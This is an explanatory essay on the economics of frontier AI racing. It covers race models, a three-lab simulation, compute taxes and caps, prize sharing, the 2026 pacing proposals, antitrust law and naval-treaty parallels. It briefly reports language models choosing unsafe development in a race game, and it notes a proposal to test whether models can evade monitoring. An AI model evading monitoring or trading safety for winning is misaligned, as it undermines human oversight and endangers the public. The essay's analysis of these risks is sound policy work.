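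Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends before disaster is certain, provided there is a level of capability beyond which a firm would not want to continue alone. The last firm still racing would stop at that level, so its rival can safely stop first. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, each firm may keep racing until disaster strikes because it expects the other to keep racing too.

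Each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. When that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. Faster monitoring doesn't always help in this middle range. A firm that can quickly detect a stop may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves this problem because each firm can stop knowing that the other will see it and follow.

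Firms can also become less careful when they know how capable their rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that if rivals are hostile enough, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Two teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut back on safety, because a slight advantage in performance decides the race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that shared information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous or safer, depending on how decisive the contest is. They let luck affect who wins and compared players who know both sides' capabilities with players who know only their own. Players who learn that they are far apart compete less, while players who learn that they are close cut more corners. If a small lead nearly guarantees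 victory, the second effect is stronger and shared information makes the race more dangerous. In a less decisive race, the first effect is usually stronger and shared information makes the race safer.

The Manhattan Project is an example of a race under poor information. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay development to allow more calculations and tests. The government pressed ahead, partly because it was unsure how much progress Germany had made.

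The lead among AI labs changes often and large budgets haven't guaranteed success, which suggests that the contest isn't very decisive. On this account, labs might therefore benefit from sharing information. But the leading labs are also closely matched, which is when learning a rival's position is most likely to make a lab cut corners. The case for letting rivals detect a broken promise is stronger than the case for continually publishing who is ahead.

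Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are more dangerous when the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. Players who trail tend to take less care over safety, and each player has a reason to rely on the other's safety work instead of doing its own.

### An assumed scenario with three labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race among three labs. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so labs that take longer know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability.

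The numbers are scenario assumptions. Gan takes three of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three labs, a period of 18 months at full speed, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and sets the decisiveness of the contest so that they choose this share. From these assumptions, the model calculates how much longer the labs would take under other rules and how much safer that would be.

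| Rules | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's interests. It nearly stops research at first, but the labs' compute still doubles every six months, and most of it serves customers. This is the clearest case of labs slowing research without restraining their spending. But Gan assumes the growth in compute and doesn't examine whether labs would still buy as much if research slowed.

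To explain why the labs race, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a 0.25% cut is enough, because the labs only have to wait a month longer for their profits. A racing lab needs a cut of about 8.3%. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which raises the required cut to 0.75%, and it needs another 7.5% to make up for the lower chance of winning.

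These two motives make the labs' race more dangerous than the common rule, but the contest's share of the difference depends on which motive Gan removes first. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the motives reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take more of it for the same chance of winning.

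Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Share of the gap due to the contest | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The contest is thus the main cause of the extra danger only at the higher of the two risk levels. Even that result partly reflects Gan's method. The labs' other motives are too weak to make them spend half their compute on research, so Gan has to make the contest strong enough to explain the rest of that spending.

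Labs in the model also won't choose to spend half their compute on research, at any level of decisiveness, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't directly comparable, because the model assumes that a rapid takeoff is already happening, which should make the risk higher. But if someone thinks the risk would be below 12% even then, the model gives them little reason to expect labs to make that choice.

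One lab achieves much less by slowing down alone, because the other two can still cause a disaster that destroys all three. If it cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Most of this fall comes from the lab's own restraint, since the chance would have dropped to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't reacted.

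The models disagree about how rivals would respond to one lab's restraint. In the spending contest with three firms, rivals raised their budgets when one firm cut back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that rivals may slow down if a firm can credibly commit to safety. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up or slow down after a small cut, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps even if it loses. With Gan's baseline numbers, they hardly respond to a small cut and slow down somewhat after a large one.

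The number of labs also makes a large difference. Two labs would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each new lab does add its own danger, labs may spend less on research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

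Labs can also respond to extra safety work by speeding up. If all three had to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

Labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule if each published every finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its research because its findings would speed up all the others. Gan treats this as an ideal case, because real labs would probably publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

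### How people and language models play a risky race

Experiments can test whether players slow down when racing is dangerous. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares how people and language models play Domingos and Han's game, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. A company moves forward by 1 if it chooses safe development and by 1.5 if it chooses unsafe development. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the companies split if they tie.

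The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including what it earned along the way. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The other company keeps its earnings. Because the risk is private, like the penalty in Tan's model, the experiment doesn't test whether a shared disaster deters anyone.

The maximum risk determines which game the companies are playing. The table gives a company's average payoff if each company makes the same choice in every round.

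| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, the companies are in a deadlock, because each does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and both earn slightly more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. At 60% and 90%, they are in an assurance game, where each does best by making the same choice as its rival. At 60%, a company should choose safety if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, but at 90%, 3% is enough.

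Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. The players were unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest risk and 98% at the middle one, but only 2% at the highest. We would expect this pattern from the amount of trust needed.

People didn't follow this pattern. They acted unsafely in 56% of the first five rounds on average, and the planned comparison between the 60% and 90% treatments showed no clear difference. Their choices depended more on what the rival had just done, and they took more risks when they were behind. If executives behave similarly, a rival's recent behavior may influence them more than a change in the estimated danger. But the participants weren't running companies, and *Humans Are More Diverse* treats the patterns in their choices as exploratory.

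The language models differed widely in how often they chose unsafely. In the first five rounds, the rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but people's play varied far more than most of the models' did.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. It chose the unsafe option anywhere from never to about a third of the time depending on the story around the game, although the rules and payoffs were the same. A language model's restraint in such a game may therefore depend more on the wording of the prompt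 than on the risk of disaster.

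## Which agreements and rules would change the incentive to outspend?

A firm deciding whether to outspend its rivals compares the cost of more compute with what winning would add to its profit. A rule can raise that cost, limit how much compute the firm may buy, or reduce that added profit. Most of the proposals that AI labs and politicians made in the autumn of 2026 concern how capable AI models may become and who checks them, so they do none of these directly. Any rule also needs someone who can detect breaches, and it achieves little if it does not cover large buyers.

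### A tax on compute

In the three-firm contest for a prize of $900 billion, each firm spends $200 billion. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 billion, so each firm buys 200 units. If a government adds a tax of $1 billion per unit, each firm buys 100 units and still spends $200 billion, half of it on the tax. Spending stays the same because a firm's chance of winning depends on its share of total compute, and $200 billion still buys the same share when every rival pays the tax too.

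The tax therefore halves the industry's compute without saving the firms any money, and each still expects a profit of $100 billion. They gain only if the government returns the revenue, for example by paying each firm $100 billion, which would double its expected profit. The payment can't depend on how much compute the firm bought, because if the government refunded each firm's own tax, the tax would have no effect.

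The prize in this contest stays the same however little compute the firms buy, but in the earlier model, three firms divide revenue that grows with the square root of total compute. Those firms build 2.8 times as much as a single owner would. A 67% tax on compute would cut their building to the single owner's level. Their joint profit would fall by 40% if the government kept the tax revenue and rise by 80% if it returned the money to them. But customers would have only 25% of the compute that is best for society, down from 69%. Such a tax does more harm than good unless compute brings dangers that its buyers don't bear.

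### A cap on compute

A cap of 100 units per firm would also halve the compute in the three-firm contest, but the firms would keep the savings. Each would spend $100 billion, still have one chance in three of winning, and expect a profit of $200 billion.

Each firm would also want to break the cap. If one secretly bought as much compute as it liked, it would spend about $224 billion, win 53% of the time and expect to make about $51 billion more than by complying. A penalty would deter this only if it exceeded $51 billion with certain detection, or about $103 billion with a 50% chance of detection. If the firms then learned that the prize was worth $1.8 trillion, the gain from cheating would rise to $300 billion, so a penalty set when returns looked modest could become too small. A tax of $1 billion per unit wouldn't hold compute down either, since each firm would go back to buying 200 units.

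Equal firms can easily agree on equal caps, but unequal firms have reason to disagree about what each firm's cap should be. Suppose one firm gets twice as much out of each unit of compute as each of the other two. The table compares two ways of halving the industry's total spending, with profits in billions of dollars.

| | Leader's chance | Leader's expected profit | Each follower's chance | Each follower's expected profit |
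|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60% | 324 | 20% | 36 |
| Every firm halves its spending | 60% | 432 | 20% | 108 |
| Same total, divided equally | 50% | 366 | 25% | 141 |

All three firms prefer either cap to none. But the leader wants cuts in proportion to current spending, and the followers want equal limits.

A firm outside the cap is a bigger problem. Without a cap, four equal firms would spend about $169 billion each and expect a profit of $56 billion each. If three of them accept caps of $100 billion, the fourth spends about $220 billion and wins 42% of the time. The capped firms still expect more profit than they would without a cap, at $73 billion each. At caps of $20 billion, they expect only $57 billion each, and the fourth firm wins 74% of the time. A loose cap that leaves one firm out can therefore suit the firms' shareholders, but it will appeal much less to a government that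 cares which country's firm wins.

Regulators could count chips more easily than most things in this industry, since few companies make them. But regulators would have to count the compute a firm uses, not only what it owns, because a cap on capital spending alone would lead firms to rent.

### Does dearer compute make AI safer?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when labs can spend compute on safety as well as on winning. Each lab buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A disaster costs every lab. With new meanings for the Greek letters, the model is

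performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* / performance^*θ*

where *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each task. The safety figure is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so a figure of 4 means an 80% chance. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe.

When the labs are identical, higher compute prices make them safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5, that a lab starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and that a price rise leads it to halve its compute for both performance and safety. If *θ* is 2, its chance rises to 85% because the weaker model is much easier to control. If *θ* is 0.5, its chance falls to 77% because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker model. Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier AI. Jensen and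 colleagues think a substantial conflict between performance and safety is more likely, which favors higher compute prices.

They also let a government or supplier charge labs different prices. A large enough subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the subsidizer wants, because the others can no longer compete and the favored lab can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. When performance and safety conflict strongly, helping the weaker lab catch up leads both to neglect safety, so it is better to help the more productive one. Subsidizing a lab that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, but if the lab is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

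Cloud companies already give selected labs cheap compute, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The circular deals described earlier work in a similar way. But suppliers choose which labs to favor for commercial reasons, and in this model the wrong choice makes a disaster more likely. The remedy, one very large subsidy, would also create a monopoly, and the model leaves out the costs to customers. It also doesn't let labs enter or leave the race, so it can't show whether more expensive compute would drive out the weakest ones.

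### Sharing the prize

Firms compete for the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets. Suppose the winner of the $900 billion contest has to license its technology to the two losers, on terms that leave $450 billion for the winner and $225 billion for each loser. The difference is now $225 billion, so each firm spends $50 billion instead of $200 billion, and its expected profit rises from $100 billion to $250 billion.

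Licensing may also reduce the firms' total profit, since three firms selling the same technology will compete on price. Much of the lost profit would go to customers. If the firms split the remaining profit in the same proportions, they would still be better off than in the original contest unless the total fell below $360 billion.

Cross-ownership has a similar effect. If the investors who control each firm own 60% of it and 20% of each rival, they get a fifth of the prize even when their own firm loses. They would then choose to spend about $133 billion. AI firms already own stakes in one another. Alphabet, for example, owns part of SpaceX, which includes xAI. But owners who profit from a rival's success also have less reason to undercut its prices, so customers may pay more.

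Sharing can also stop research that is worth doing. Suppose that a new training method costs $60 billion to develop. A lab that kept it to itself would earn $100 billion, but if all three labs had it, each would earn $30 billion. A lab that must publish won't pay for the research, even though the three labs together would earn $90 billion. In Gan's model of AI research, openly releasing every finding immediately removes the race, but it doesn't settle who pays for the research. The labs could solve this by sharing the cost, at $20 billion each.

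Even without research costs, reducing the first firm's advantage can make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately first. An early release wins a larger market share and shows both firms whether the technology is safe. Premature releases become more likely as the first firm's advantage grows and as the two technologies become more alike. But if private testing is imprecise, each firm may hold back, hoping its rival will take the risk of releasing first, even when both would profit more if both released early.

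Choi and colleagues also find that a firm with no competitors should sometimes pay for only part of the harm it causes. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of the firm's profit, the firm receives a third of the product's benefits, so it will make the socially best choice if it is liable for a third of the harm. Full liability would make it too cautious. With two firms, liability alone isn't enough, because each still wants to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation where the advantage of moving first is hard to reduce.

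### What labs and politicians proposed in 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Pacing, as Amodei defined it, does not mean halting training. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier lab with employee-like access, that labs in democratic countries agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

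On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord asks each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. In Gan's simulations, if the audits made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

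The accord would cover too few firms to restrain spending, even if it were meant to. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Oracle wasn't among the six signatories either. Based on the October guidance, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle account for about $460 billion of the roughly $800 billion that the five largest spenders plan to spend in 2026.

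On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safeguards improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common standards would spare a cautious lab that disadvantage. As in the earlier games, OpenAI was asking for assurance that rivals would hold back too.

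OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the same eight days earlier without naming a first limit or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that this measure misses much of what makes models capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of several OpenAI models, in which GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 and o3 scored 0.902 on a measure of prediction error closely related to perplexity, where lower is better. But o3 was more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on an index of general ability. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Its advantage comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards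 a model for completing tasks. Kaplan expected a limit on prediction error alone to push labs toward more reinforcement learning. He preferred to combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors inside the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build the next.

On November 30, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would combine risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei explicitly preferred this approach to capping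 compute, but he didn't propose values for the thresholds.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Estimates for 2027 imply that the five largest spenders would invest well over $1 trillion in that time.

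| Proposal | What it would limit | Whom it would bind | Limits compute purchases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing; it asks for controls and audits | Nobody legally; six companies signed | No |
| OpenAI's limits | Capability, until safeguards are sufficient | Labs that agree | Only indirectly |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Capability, and the use of new models to build their successors | Frontier labs | Only indirectly |
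| Draft SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, if the government requires it | Developers under US law | Only indirectly |

The indirect effect could still be large for a lab. In the earlier example of idle compute, if a speed limit cut what a lab could recover from each dollar spent on idle compute from 80 cents to 50, the lab would need a 50% chance of customer demand before buying more, up from 29%. A lab unsure of its revenue would then order less. A cloud company with customers waiting would be barely affected, and could sell the capacity elsewhere.

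### Why competition law gets in the way

An agreement among rivals to build less can have the same effect as a cartel. In the three-firm model with revenue that grows with the square root of compute, suppose the firms agree to build only what a single owner would. They stop overspending and their joint profit rises by 80%, but they also cut the supply of compute by 64%, and its price rises by 67%. A competition authority can't tell from the agreement whether the firms wanted to prevent waste, reduce a danger or raise prices.

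American courts generally treat an agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, whatever the firms' reasons. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". That wording is broad enough to cover agreements to slow research as well as agreements to spend less, although the article allows exemptions when customers get a fair share of the benefits.

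Safety is a weak defense to an antitrust claim in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because it would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that justification. Official encouragement doesn't give firms immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and the Court held that tacit approval by government officials would not have protected them. AI firms that agreed to build fewer data centers could not safely rely on a president's signature on a voluntary accord.

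Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the US Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and safety standards instead of condemning them outright. The training method that three labs could afford only together might qualify. Gan also sees reason to treat limits on research differently from limits on output. Slower research frees compute for customers, so an agreement to slow research doesn't have to reduce supply the way an agreement to limit data centers does. However, customers would wait longer for better models, and Gan's model has no prices, so Gan can't use it to show that an exemption would be harmless.

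Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, his plan includes an antitrust waiver. Congress could pass an exemption for agreements on pacing, preferably one that didn't cover agreements on prices or the supply of compute to customers. It could also have a regulator set the limits, so the firms would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.

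### Would limits protect the leading firms?

The strongest evidence for the critics' suspicion is that restraint can be profitable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other established firms because newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company currently in the lead.

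Critics also doubt that outsiders can verify voluntary restraint. Anthropic says it postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as exempt safety research. Embedded evaluators could check the schedule and the exemptions, but their independence is also disputed. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

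Whether the complaint about newcomers holds depends on which developers a law covers. The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A small startup would be exempt, but a firm trying to join the leaders would have to meet the same requirements as them with less revenue.

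Different limits also favor different firms. A capability threshold stops the leader first and lets followers catch up, so it protects the leading group more than the leader itself. A cap based on current spending preserves the leader's advantage, as in the table of unequal firms. A freeze on new data centers would favor the firm that had already built the most.

A government can cap compute without letting the firms keep the savings if it auctions the permits. In the three-firm contest, permits for the 300 units allowed would sell for about $1 billion each. Every firm would again spend $200 billion and expect a profit of $100 billion, as under the tax. A firm that supports free permits but opposes an auction of the same number probably wants the savings as well as the safety.

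### What a cap leaves out

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how rivals respond when an agreement limits only some of what they compete with. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and other capital ships. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Battleships were well suited to a treaty because they were few, large and slow to build. The five navies saved money by cancelling or scrapping many of them.

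The Washington treaty also capped the total tonnage of each navy's aircraft carriers, but not of its cruisers or submarines. A cruiser could displace no more than 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than eight inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked. The navies soon began building cruisers right up to that limit. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on a total for cruisers in 1927, and Britain, Japan and the United States did not accept one until they met in London in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

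The amount a cap on chip spending would save depends on what firms can use instead of chips. Suppose each firm in the three-firm contest spends a total of $200 billion without a cap, and a rule then limits its chip spending to $20 billion.

| What else improves a firm's chance of winning | Spending on chips, $ billions | Spending on the alternative, $ billions | Total, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
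| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Research that multiplies what chips can do | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| A substitute half as good per dollar | 20 | 160 | 180 |
| A substitute just as good | 20 | 180 | 200 |

In the second row, the firm spends $100 billion on research both before and after the cap. In the third, the cap saves only a tenth of the money but halves the firm's total capability. A cap on chips could therefore slow AI development considerably and still do little for shareholders.

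If an agreement limited compute, firms would most likely compete on better algorithms instead, as navies did with cruisers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, and many with far less. A rule aimed at training runs above that size would have missed them. For much the same reason, the June framework would over time replace its compute threshold with one based on capability.

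But limits on algorithms would be harder to verify than limits on ships. The New Indian Express contrasts Amodei's proposed speed limit with the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which capped missiles that satellites could see. Satellites can't show what a data center's chips are being used for. The newspaper also cites the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, which left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Enforcing a limit on research speed would require inspectors inside the labs, whereas enforcing a limit on chips could start with sales records.

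If the United States capped compute within its borders, American firms could build in other countries, so the cap would have to cover a firm's compute wherever the firm built or rented it. Foreign rivals would still be exempt, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in changing that. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

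Chips age faster than battleships. Under the Washington treaty, a navy normally had to keep a capital ship for 20 years before replacing it, so a limit in tons stayed meaningful for a long time. If a new generation of chips arrived every two years and did twice the work of the last, a cap on the number of chips would let a firm's compute grow eightfold in six years. The cap would have to apply to computing power instead, and the firms would have to renegotiate it each time better algorithms let them do more with the same computing power.
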